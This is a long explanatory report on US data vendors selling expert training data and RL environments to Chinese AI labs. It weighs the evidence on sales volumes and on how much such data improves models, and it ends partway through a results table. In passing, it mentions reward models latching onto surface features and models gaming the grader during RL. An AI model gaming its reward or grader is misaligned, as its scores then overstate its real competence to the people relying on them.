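# Does selling expert human feedback data to foreign AI labs help them catch up with US frontier models?

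## What expert feedback data is and what the claim says

Expert feedback data is AI training material produced by people with professional or research-level skill. It consists of worked answers, corrections, rankings, grades, and the criteria behind the grades. Data vendors recruit doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists to write it, then sell it to AI labs. The biggest vendors are American, and some of them sell to Chinese labs as well as American ones. Critics say those sales help foreign labs catch up with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

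In November 2026 a congressional investigation took up the complaint. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC models" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). This finding does not establish how much the purchased data improves those models. The committees attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

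### Two stages of training

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. After pretraining, it has learned many facts but is poor at answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pretrained. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations and the weekday on which 2009 began.

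Post-training follows pretraining and teaches the model to do tasks well. Lambert divides the methods into three groups. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. Preference fine-tuning uses preference data, which records which of two or more answers a person judged better, to push the model towards the kind people prefer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well.

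Expert judgment matters most in this second stage, post-training, because every example in it reflects a judgment about what a good answer is. A wrong correction here teaches the model the error directly, whereas a foolish forum post in pretraining has little effect among billions of others. A machine can judge software, since code either runs or does not. But Dzieza and Field (2025) point out in *Feeding the machine*, an article for The Verge, that no universal test exists for a good legal brief, and that judging medical advice takes medical training.

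### One hour of a lawyer's work

Suppose a small business asks a model how to leave a supply contract. The contract renews for another year on 31 December unless one side gives written notice at least 60 days before that date, and today is 10 November. The model replies (answer A) that notice sent today will end the contract, and that the business could also check for other ways out. Notice sent today would be too late, because the deadline was 1 November.

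A lawyer working for a data vendor rewrites the answer. Her version tells the business that the deadline for giving notice has passed and that it should look for a clause allowing termination at will or for breach. She adds that some US states require certain suppliers to send a reminder before an automatic renewal, and that the business should still give notice now to stop the contract from renewing again the following year. She then ranks answer A below answer B, another attempt by the same model that gets the deadline right but offers nothing more. She also lists what a good answer must contain.

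The question and her rewritten answer together form a fine-tuning example. The model predicts her answer word by word, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make her wording more probable. After enough such examples, the model handles renewal clauses more as she would. But the example doesn't show which of her sentences mattered most or what was wrong with answer A.

Her ranking makes a preference pair: the question, B as the better answer, A as the worse. Labs often feed many such pairs to a separate reward model, which learns to give any answer a number, r. The standard form takes the probability that a person prefers B to A to be

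P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

so equal numbers mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training fits the numbers to the human choices as closely as it can, and the language model then practises against the reward model's scores. A pair is quick to make, but it holds little. It contains no record that the deadline was what counted, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, warn that reward models built from pairs tend to latch on to surface features such as length and formatting.

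The lawyer's list of what a good answer contains is a rubric, a set of criteria written by an expert for scoring an answer. It follows the format of *PRBench*, a public set of law and finance tasks from the data vendor Scale AI. For *PRBench*, 182 professionals wrote true-or-false criteria, each covering one point, with weights from +10 for essential points to −10 for errors that ruin the answer (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025).

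| Criterion: the answer contains… | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | A later attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the conclusion that the time for notice has passed | +10 | no | yes | yes |
| advice to look for another right to end the contract | +7 | yes | no | yes |
| a mention of state laws that require a reminder | +5 | no | no | no |
| advice to give notice now against the following year's renewal | +3 | no | no | yes |
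| the false assurance that notice today stops this renewal | −9 | yes | no | no |
| **Score** | | (7 − 9) / 25 = −0.08 | 10 / 25 = 0.40 | 20 / 25 = 0.80 |

The score is the sum of the weights of all criteria marked "yes", divided by the sum of the positive weights, which is 25 here. Answer A earns 7 points for pointing to other exits and loses 9 for the false assurance, so it scores −0.08. The lawyer's own answer would score 1.

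In RL, the score becomes the reward. Suppose the model's four new attempts at the question score 0.80, 0.40, 0.40 and −0.08, for an average of 0.38. A common algorithm compares each score with that average. Training then makes the wording of the 0.80 attempt more likely and that of the −0.08 attempt less likely, with little change for the other two, and the model tries again. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 attempts per question. One version of their reward uses nearly the same sum, except that they worded errors as things a good answer avoids.

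No lawyer has to read these attempts. Another AI model marks them against the rubric, and Akyürek and colleagues found that a good one does this about as reliably as a person. On 101 tasks the model GPT-4.1 agreed with experts at 0.80 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and experts agreed with each other at 0.81. The lawyer's hour can therefore score any number of attempts, in any lab that holds the file, which is a large part of why a rubric is worth selling as a finished product. (An hour is optimistic. People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field that ten hours or more on a single one is not unusual, and the median legal rubric in PRBench has 17 criteria where this one has five.)

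### From rankings to simulated workplaces

In the early chatbot years, feedback data consisted mainly of simple rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which Lambert treats as foundational, describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. The early method was to fine-tune a model on written examples, train a reward model on human preferences, and then run reinforcement learning against that reward model. Vendors supplied the raters, who had to know more as chatbots improved.

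The product changed after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed how much RL could improve a model at maths and coding, where a program can check the result. Labs wanted similar gains on work that has no answer key, and used rubrics as a substitute. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which a mix of checkable problems and rubric-scored open questions worked better than either alone. In another, expert-written criteria replaced programmed checks for models ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

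Vendors now also sell RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs where a model practises tasks and a grader scores its work. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the business for the research group Epoch AI. They describe clones of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal, and report fast growth in environments for office work such as filing expense reports. An environment built around the contract case might give the model a folder with the contract, two amendments and a year of email. The model would have to find the clause, work out the date and draft the letter. The grader could be the lawyer's rubric plus a check that the letter is in the right place.

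The difficulty of such tasks has to suit the model being trained. The model learns from comparing its attempts, so it learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks pitched at a frontier model may therefore be too hard for a buyer's weaker model. A lab can also skip RL and fine-tune on recordings of successful attempts. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs tend to do this because large RL systems are hard to build.

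Vendors make some of this data to order for a single buyer and sell some as finished, off-the-shelf datasets that several buyers can purchase. The worry about know-how is strongest for off-the-shelf datasets, because a Chinese lab may be buying one whose design the vendor refined while serving American customers.

### The claim in four premises

Dagher (2026) makes the fullest case against the sales in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an essay for the website Lawfare. In Dagher's account, a lab trains a model, finds what it still cannot do, and returns to the vendor for data that addresses the weakness, and years of this have concentrated know-how in a few American firms. The work also takes considerable labour. For one recent test suite, the vendor Mercor had 256 professionals, with nearly 13 years' experience on average, spend five to ten days building simulated companies. Dagher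 concludes that such firms should not sell to Chinese labs.

Fenkell (2026) makes the case more briefly on behalf of Scale AI in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*. Fenkell argues that the data contains its makers' expertise and reflects the priorities of the labs that commissioned it, so selling it to a rival country's labs helps narrow the American lead. Scale AI has a commercial interest in this argument because it does not sell to Chinese labs and competes with firms that do.

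Taken apart, the argument rests on four premises:

1. Effect: training on the data makes a model better.
2. Transfer: the know-how behind the data travels with the dataset.
3. Scarcity: the buyer could not soon get the like elsewhere.
4. Bottleneck: data is among the things holding the buyer back.

All four must be at least partly true for the sales to bring a foreign lab closer to the frontier in the way critics describe, and any one of them could be false even if the other three are true.

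If the effect premise were false, a lab could buy ten thousand contract rubrics, train a model on them, and waste its money, because the model would score well on those ten thousand questions but do no better than before on a lease it had never seen.

Some expertise does transfer, since the file contains the lawyer's criteria. But the argument also requires the file to save the buyer the months that the vendor and its earlier customers spent learning which questions expose a weakness, how hard to make them, and how to keep a model from gaming the grader. Some of that is tacit know-how, skill that people have but have not written down. Without it, the same dataset might improve an American lab's model but do little for the buyer's. Or it might improve the buyer's model on renewal clauses but leave the lab just as dependent on the vendor for the next topic. Dagher's own evidence mostly places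 the know-how inside the vendors, which could sell data for years without revealing how they make it.

If the data were not scarce, a lab that could not buy it would hire its own lawyers, or start from a public set such as PRBench, and have something as good within weeks. A sale saves the buyer at most the time its next-best source would have taken. Dagher partly concedes this, accepting that China might replicate some of the data but arguing that it would have to use scarce computing power and labour to do so. That would still be a burden, but a smaller one than going without the data.

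The bottleneck premise fails if the lab already has more good tasks than it has chips to train on. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a vendor, that RL training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. A lab short of chips would have to leave extra rubrics unused until it had computing to spare. Dagher calls high-quality data an essential ingredient of AI training and the scarcest one. Even if that is right for the industry as a whole, the premise depends on whether a particular Chinese lab would move faster with more of this data.

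### What "accelerates catch-up" can mean

People who say the sales help foreign labs catch up faster may mean any of three outcomes. The mildest is that the buyer's next release handles contracts better than it would have without the data. This requires little more than the effect premise and a buyer able to train on the data.

Narrowing the gap is harder than improving a model. The gap is the number of months by which a lab's or a country's best models trail the frontier, so it depends on the progress of both sides. Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind, and the data brings its next model forward by one month. The gap falls to five months if the American labs keep to their old schedule. If they buy the same off-the-shelf dataset and also gain a month, the gap stays at six months, and both sides have better models. Fenkell's remark about the American lead is a claim about the gap, so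 showing that some Chinese model improved would not be enough to prove it.

The outcome that would matter most is a lasting increase in how fast the buyer develops models. Its staff would learn something about training that speeds up work on every later model, even after the purchases stop. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Forbes report that ready-made data may cut the time Chinese labs spend testing training approaches. That would speed up their work for as long as the deliveries continue. For the increase to last, the buyer has to learn how to make the next dataset or do without it, which is transfer in the demanding sense.

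The claim is about foreign labs in general, but nearly all the evidence concerns China. Dagher discusses no other buyer, and the press investigations that EconoTimes summarises looked at Chinese labs. The same four premises apply to a lab in Paris or Seoul, but they might be true of one lab and false of another. US export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy, which directly affects the bottleneck premise. A lab with freer access to chips could be limited more by data, and could gain more from the same purchase.

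## What has been sold, to whom and for how much

Most of what the public knows about the trade comes from two press investigations, one by Anna Tong in Forbes on 5 August 2026 and one in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 11 November. In early December, one of the sellers confirmed the trade during a quarrel between vendors. There is now good evidence that American firms sell to Chinese labs, but poor evidence of how much they sell.

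### The sellers and their customers

| Vendor | Reported Chinese business | Amount | Evidence that it took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | software-engineering environments for Alibaba; other Chinese clients | about 2% of revenue in April to June 2026; later "under 1%" | strong: the company confirms Chinese clients, and both investigations point to Alibaba |
| AfterQuery | customers not named | at least $50 million in recurring revenue | fair: a specific figure, but from one investigation |
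| Surge AI | Moonshot and Z.ai | no figure | fair that it sells to China, weaker on who buys |
| Turing | customers not named | no figure | thin: press reports name the firm and give little else |
| Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint, Invisible | work of various kinds for Chinese labs | no figure | one investigation, with evidence that varies by firm |
| Appen (Australian) | a growing business with Chinese model builders | no figure | fair: one news report |

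Mercor's reported sale to Alibaba is the best-documented transaction, because two outlets with different material identified the same buyer. Forbes described communications that suggested purchase arrangements between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify what Alibaba bought. ChinaTalk then reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold Alibaba RL environments for software engineering, as EconoTimes reports. A guide that Mercor published in September describes how it trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on tasks written by specialists. This is weak evidence of a sale, since Mercor could do that without having Alibaba as a customer and the guide does not mention a purchase.

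The largest reported amount is AfterQuery's recurring revenue from Chinese customers, which Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter that retells the Forbes investigation, puts at $50 million or more. Recurring revenue usually means the current rate of sales projected over a year, so AfterQuery may not have received all of this money yet. The yearly figure could be based on only a few months of contracts, because the company has grown very fast. Its valuation rose from $300 million in April 2026 to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

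SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, believed that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai and that these helped the labs' models. EconoTimes keeps the word "believed", but Dagher's essay for Lawfare reports that SemiAnalysis "wrote" that Surge sells to the two labs, which makes an analyst's belief look more like an observed fact. Forbes reports that Surge also held small contracts with the US Army and Air Force while it served Chinese companies. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, says that the New York Post asked Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing for comment in late August and none replied.

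ChinaTalk named nine firms, these four and the five that share a row in the table. It warned that the type of work and the evidence varied by firm. Being listed therefore doesn't show that a firm sold RL environments, let alone ones it had first built for an American lab. Some may have done much simpler work, such as supplying people to rank answers.

The evidence is a little clearer on what Chinese labs want than on what they have received. Roko's Basilisk describes American vendors who went to Seoul expecting to meet American labs and instead met Chinese ones with lists of what they wanted to buy. Tencent had prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, but the request doesn't show that it bought any. ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have military or criminal uses, but its investigation did not establish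 that the reported sales covered either subject. The only product anybody has identified is the software-engineering environments for Alibaba, and we can infer little from it about the trade in legal or medical judgment.

Vendors have a commercial reason to look for customers in China. American labs cut their spending on data from time to time, and vendors respond by trying new countries and new kinds of client, as The Information explained in an article on Appen, *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*. Appen, one of the oldest data vendors, has turned increasingly to Chinese labs. It is Australian, so the usual complaint about American vendors doesn't apply to its sales, and totals for spending with American vendors don't include them.

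Scale AI, by contrast, gave up its work for ByteDance in 2024, so the trade has existed in some form for at least two years. ByteDance was still interested two years later, when its executives were discussing the size of the market with other American vendors.

### Mercor's quarrel with its rivals

In early December 2026 the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* relays Forbes's coverage of the dispute for a Russian business site. The critics accused Mercor of selling data connected to its work for OpenAI and Anthropic to China. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company has Chinese clients, said they account for under 1% of revenue, and denied that Mercor was helping anyone copy the American labs' models.

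The accusers compete with Mercor for the same contracts and staff. In February, Mercor recruiters had written to Micro1 employees promising an "extremely aggressive offer", according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). This rivalry doesn't make the charge false, and people who run data companies are well placed to know how the business works. But it is a reason to give more weight to what Foody conceded than to what the rivals alleged, because Foody had strong reason to deny the Chinese business and did not.

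The charge could mean that Mercor handed over files that OpenAI or Anthropic had paid for exclusive access to, which would probably be a breach of contract. It could also mean that Mercor sold off-the-shelf datasets it had refined while working for those labs, which could be legal. Foody's denial is about copying models, so it doesn't rule out such sales.

Foody's "under 1%" can nearly be reconciled with the 2% that Forbes had reported four months earlier. The 2% covered April to June 2026, when Mercor was growing quickly. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, and its June pace was equal to $2 billion a year, according to financial documents obtained by The Information and described in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), an article for a Chinese technology outlet. Mercor expected to reach a pace of $2.8 billion a year by December.

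Since revenue was rising, the second quarter must have brought in more than half of the $614 million. Two per cent of that quarter's revenue was therefore at least $6 million, or about $25 million a year. At June's faster pace, it would be $40 million a year. If Chinese sales stayed flat while the company's revenue grew to $2.8 billion a year, their share would have fallen to between 0.9% and 1.4%. That growth alone could explain most of the difference. The rest might come from how each side defines a Chinese client, or from a real fall in sales.

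Even one per cent of $2.8 billion is $28 million. A Chinese competitor with about that much in orders recently reached a $1 billion valuation, according to the headline of The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. Mercor seems to be staying in the market. It has hired an engagement manager for Asia and plans to open an office there in 2027, partly to win more Chinese model developers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

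### Testing the $500 million estimate

Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Nearly every later discussion repeats this number, but it is poorly sourced. Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs in the data business, who got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Roko's Basilisk describes the executives' figures as estimates of market size. A Tencent executive would know Tencent's spending but would have to guess at most of the rest.

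The people in this chain may also have had reasons to give a high figure. A buyer that describes a large market attracts more vendors, who then compete on price, and a vendor looking for investors wants its market to look large. There is no sign that anyone inflated the number deliberately, but it has changed with repetition, from "about $500 million" in EconoTimes to "over $500 million" in Dagher's essay. It covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for RL environments, so spending on high-level expertise must be less than the total. It also excludes anything that labs might get without paying, for instance through a breach like the one at Mercor that ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* discusses.

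The reported sales add up to $90 million, or 18% of the $500 million estimate, which leaves $410 million unaccounted for. The total includes $50 million from AfterQuery and $40 million from Mercor, which is 2% of Mercor's $2 billion pace. The Mercor figure is generous because June was busier than the rest of the quarter. On Foody's later figure, Mercor would contribute less than $20 million, and more than $430 million would be unaccounted for.

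The seven firms remaining on ChinaTalk's list would need to average almost $59 million each in sales to Chinese labs to account for the missing $410 million. That average is more than the reported minimum for AfterQuery. Surge is the obvious candidate for a larger portion. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion, though the outlet is little known and the figure needs better support. To account for the full $410 million alone, Surge would need to have made 29% of that revenue from Chinese sales, around fifteen times the share that Forbes reported for Mercor. A 5% share would be $70 million, leaving $340 million unexplained.

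The $500 million estimate could still be right, because AfterQuery's figure is a minimum, Surge has probably grown since 2025, and Chinese labs may buy from American firms that no reporter has named. But reported sales account for less than a fifth of the estimate, and the only evidence for the rest is what the executives said.

A Chinese trade report puts the country's whole budget for high-end data at roughly 1 to 2 billion yuan (about $150 million to $300 million), including purchases from both Chinese and American vendors. This estimate and the $500 million figure for purchases from the United States can both be right only if much of the $500 million goes on simpler labelling, or if the Chinese budget omits what these companies spend through foreign subsidiaries. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses.

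Prices in China also provide a rough check on the $500 million estimate. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 硅星人Pro, cites people in the industry who say that a record of a user's behavior in an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete recording of a work task for around 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). Single orders worth millions or tens of millions of yuan are normal. At the same exchange rate, $500 million is about 3.4 billion yuan, enough for some 110 orders of 30 million yuan each. Divided among six labs over a year, that is about one such order per lab every three weeks. Large companies could sustain that, so the prices do not rule out the estimate.

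The same article reports that Chinese labs have become stricter buyers. They now calculate the return on a purchase, compare a model's performance with and without the data, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. This is mild evidence that the data has some value to them, because a lab that runs such tests has little reason to reorder data that fails them. Yearly sales could also fall, since a lab can stop ordering as quickly as it started.

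Together, the reports are consistent with total sales of anywhere between about $100 million and $500 million a year. A total in the upper half of that range would require large sales that nobody has yet traced to a seller.

### What the money comes to for each lab

Even if the whole $500 million is real, it averages $83 million for each of the six labs. Each leading American lab reportedly spent roughly $1 billion on such data in 2025, about twelve times as much. If the Chinese trade report is closer to the truth, the average Chinese lab spends $25 million to $50 million on high-end data from all sources, and the American labs spend 20 to 40 times as much.

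*Feeding the machine* implies an even wider difference. It cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that labs would spend more than $10 billion in 2025, with the vast majority coming from about five companies, or close to $2 billion each. That is hard to believe given vendors' revenues. Two of the biggest sellers, Surge and Mercor, together took in about $2 billion, based on Surge's reported $1.4 billion and Mercor's 2025 revenue of below $614 million. The figure of $1 billion per lab is safer for 2025. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier, so American spending has probably risen since 2025, and a comparison within 2026 would likely show a ratio above twelve.

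The average also hides differences between buyers. ByteDance and Tencent are enormous companies with many uses for AI, while Moonshot is a start-up. If two or three large companies account for most of the purchases, the smaller labs may be spending far less than $83 million each. A lab that spent $200 million would be much closer to what US labs spend than the average suggests.

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts it hires, so $83 million would buy about $55 million of their time. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is 550,000 hours, or about 275 people working full time for a year. A lab could cover many professions with that many people, though not in the depth that $1 billion would allow.

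This conversion holds for data made to order. Off-the-shelf data costs less for the same amount of work because several buyers share the expense. Suppose a vendor spends $3 million on a dataset and sells it to four labs at $1.5 million each. The vendor doubles its money, and each lab gets $3 million of work for half the price. A Chinese lab that bought mostly off-the-shelf datasets could therefore get far more expert work than its spending implies, and the twelvefold difference in spending would overstate the difference in data.

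It is unknown how much of the Chinese spending goes on such datasets. ChinaTalk noted that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, but neither it nor Forbes gave a figure. That share probably matters more to the claim about catching up than whether the total is $300 million or $500 million.

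## How much a finished dataset improves a model

Expert data makes Chinese models better, at least at work that resembles the data. Since January 2026, Mercor and Surge AI have used their own datasets to further train models from Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot, and have published the scores before and after. They can do this because the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. A Chinese lab that bought the same data would probably do something similar with a newer model. Most scores rose by 3 to 15 percentage points after training on fewer than 2,000 tasks, though both companies sell the data they were testing.

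### The APEX-Agents test

Mercor measures its results on APEX-Agents, its own test of professional office work. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks, divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The tasks take place in 33 simulated projects, which Mercor calls worlds. (These are the simulated companies that Dagher cites as evidence of how much labour such data takes.) A world holds 166 files on average, along with email, chat, a calendar and the usual office programs. One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from one file and the earnings from another. Professionals estimate that the average task takes 1.8 hours.

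The experts who wrote the tasks also wrote a rubric for each, with four criteria on average. The AI model Gemini 3 Flash marks answers against these rubrics. Experts independently marked 747 of the same items, and the model's marks matched theirs 98.5% of the time.

The main score, Pass@1, is the chance that a model completes a randomly chosen task in a single attempt. Completing a task means meeting every criterion. Vidgen and colleagues ran each model eight times on every task, worked out its success rate on each, and averaged the 480 rates:

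Pass@1 = (1/480) × Σ (successful attempts at task i / 8)

Pass@1 gives no partial credit, so the supply-contract attempt that scored 0.80 would fail because it left out the state laws on reminders. A small improvement can therefore raise Pass@1 a lot if the model already nearly finishes many tasks. A model that is far from finishing can improve a good deal without any gain in Pass@1. Vidgen and colleagues also report a mean score, the average share of criteria met, which rises more gradually as a model improves.

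In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score on the test, at 24.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 23.0%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 4.0%. But Kimi completed 14.4% of the tasks at least once when given eight attempts at each, so RL would have had some successes to reinforce.

### Mercor's three training runs

*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that in the first run, Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, trained Z.ai's GLM 4.6 on 874 tasks from Mercor. The tasks were set in 50 worlds, none of which appear in APEX-Agents. Applied Compute used only RL and went through the set once. Pass@1 nearly doubled, and in corporate law it tripled.

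Doubling the score added less than four percentage points, because GLM 4.6 started at 3.8%, or about 18 of 480 tasks. The trained model completed fewer than 37 tasks and remained far behind Gemini 3 Flash. Still, one of the published examples suggests a real change in how the model worked. When asked whether a company's payouts to shareholders complied with US tax law, the original GLM 4.6 read a few files and wrote a professional-looking memo that wrongly cleared the company. The trained version looked up the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the payments with short programs, and found that one shareholder had received too much.

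In February Mercor roughly doubled the data. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Applied Compute trained GLM 4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. The trained model scored 26.6% in corporate law, the highest score anyone had recorded in that field. It ranked fourth overall by mean score, while the original GLM 4.7 ranked 17th. It also used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per task, mostly because it opened long files that the original often failed to find.

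The comparison with GLM 4.7 is imperfect because the two models ran in different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds it the results. Foody and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. They think GLM 4.7's harness was more helpful, which would make the true gain larger than the measured one. But GLM 4.7 kept repeating broken tool calls in that harness, so it may have been a poor fit for the model.

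The September run is the most relevant to the sales because Mercor trained on an off-the-shelf dataset like those it offers buyers. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that training on 1,928 tasks raised the average share of test tasks that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B completed in a single attempt (Pass@1) from 16.11% to 27.29%, or from about 77 tasks to about 131. The model gained most in management consulting, while a smaller Qwen model with 35 billion parameters gained most in corporate law.

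The trained Qwen model scored 27.29%, above the best score from January. But January's leaders were old by September, and Mercor was already making comparisons with two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its February article. Scores from different months also come from different set-ups. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agent tools that uses the same 480 tasks, warns against comparing its scores with Mercor's public leaderboard, which runs every model at its highest reasoning effort and on the latest version of the software. The safest conclusion is that the data moved a Chinese model past the frontier of eight months earlier, but we can't tell from these scores how many months the data saved.

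### How Mercor trained the model

Mercor worked with the team behind SkyRL, a free RL program from the University of California, Berkeley, and published the whole procedure:

1. The team ran an untrained model through the training tasks and read the records of its failures, looking for those that were the software's fault. The PowerPoint tool, for instance, returned an empty reply even when it had worked. On the smaller Qwen model, fixing such faults raised the average reward from 22.74% to 28.69% before any training.
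2. They divided the computers between producing attempts and updating the model, and tuned both halves so that neither waited long for the other. The large model worked on 300 attempts at once.
3. They trained on just 32 tasks, to check that a model could learn them at all. Tasks that involved editing files turned out to be hard to learn, which led the team to a fault in how the grader compared files.
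4. They tried variations of the training method on the smaller model. The most useful one gave every task equal weight, so that tasks with very long attempts no longer dominated. It added 3.9 points.
5. They trained the large model with the best settings, using RL with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand.
6. They tested the result on the 480 APEX-Agents tasks, then again in a different harness, and then on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Most of the gain survived the change of harness, and the model improved on Terminal-Bench as well. Its scores on two tests of academic knowledge stayed about the same.

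Mercor concludes that algorithms mattered less than data because the best adjustment added 3.9 points, while the training as a whole added 10 to 12. This comparison is unfair because the 10 to 12 points come from the data and the method together. Mercor also did not train a model on cheaper tasks in the same format to see how much the experts had added. It estimates that the repairs in the first step improved the model about as much as one full pass through the data, so a buyer who skipped them would gain less from the same files.

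### Office tasks that improved coding

Surge AI has published more experiments than Mercor, and it tests its models mostly on benchmarks that other organisations built. An early paper, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks in a simulated customer-support department. The model's pass rate on 150 unseen tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, and its scores on three outside tests of tool use rose by between 4.5 and 7.4 points.

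*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, August 2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, on 363 office tasks that involved spreadsheets, documents, web research and calendars. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model still improved on SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects.

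| Test | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge's own unseen tasks | office work | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 | calling software functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The gain in the first row looks the largest, but it rests on only 40 tasks, of which the model solved four before training and eleven after. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, and the model solved about 42 more of them after training. Ritchie and colleagues examined 77 coding tasks that it had newly solved, which implies that it also failed about 35 that it had solved before. The gains outnumber the losses by too much to be luck.

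Ritchie and colleagues think the model learned to keep track of a long task and check its own work. The coding records fit that explanation. The share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. If they are right, a lab could buy data on one subject and improve its model at another, which would make it hard to predict the model's gains from a list of the lab's purchases.

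But the model didn't learn only from the 363 tasks. It first imitated 3,000 recordings of Kimi K2.6, a stronger Chinese model, successfully completing the office tasks. Surge AI explained in its first report on the experiment that the original Qwen model failed too often to start with RL. Some of the improvement may therefore be distillation from Kimi, which demonstrated its methods on the expert tasks. Ritchie and colleagues also acknowledge that the team had no comparison model trained on an equal amount of coding data.

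Surge reported a gain of 17.3 points on its own unseen tasks in its first report and 17.5 in the later paper. In a further post, it published two tables labelled as corrected, one for the unseen tasks and one for tool use, without explaining in the text what had changed. The corrections probably don't matter much, since the gains on Toolathlon and BFCL-V4 are identical in the first report and the paper. The coding result appeared only after the first report.

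The first report's comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a worse problem. Surge wrote that the trained model came within about one point of GPT-5.5 on Toolathlon, but it used GPT-5.5's score at medium reasoning effort. At its highest effort, GPT-5.5 has an official score of 55.6%, compared with the trained model's 31.8%. Toolathlon is also a less independent test than it seems, because Surge sold the training tasks as part of a collection called "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon". Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) also report in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* that early Toolathlon scores influenced which model family they trained and which model they had it imitate. The coding result is therefore better evidence than the Toolathlon result.

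### Expert coding tasks on a strong Chinese model

The best evidence that a finished dataset improves a model comes from an experiment on a model that was already good at coding. In October, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts (*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, 2026). The experiment resembles the known trade, because software-engineering environments are the only product that reporters have traced to a Chinese buyer.

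A thousand of the tasks required a change to an existing program, and 700 required work on the command line. Hidden checks graded each attempt. The reward was the share of checks on the requested work that the attempt passed (0.25 for 3 of 12). An attempt that broke anything that had worked before earned zero, even if it passed all of those checks.

Partial credit leaves fewer tasks on which every attempt scores the same and the model learns nothing. Under an all-or-nothing reward, if the model completes a task with probability q each time, the chance that eight attempts all score the same is

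q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

This is 43% for a task that the model completes one time in ten, and 66% for one that it completes one time in twenty. With partial credit, the model can learn even from tasks it never completes, provided someone has broken the request into requirements that a program can check separately. Mehta and colleagues had experts do this for every task, which is an example of how careful writing can make a task more useful for training.

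The whole run took 64 Nvidia H200 chips and about 14,000 attempts. Scores rose on all six outside tests:

| Test | Tasks | Before | After | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
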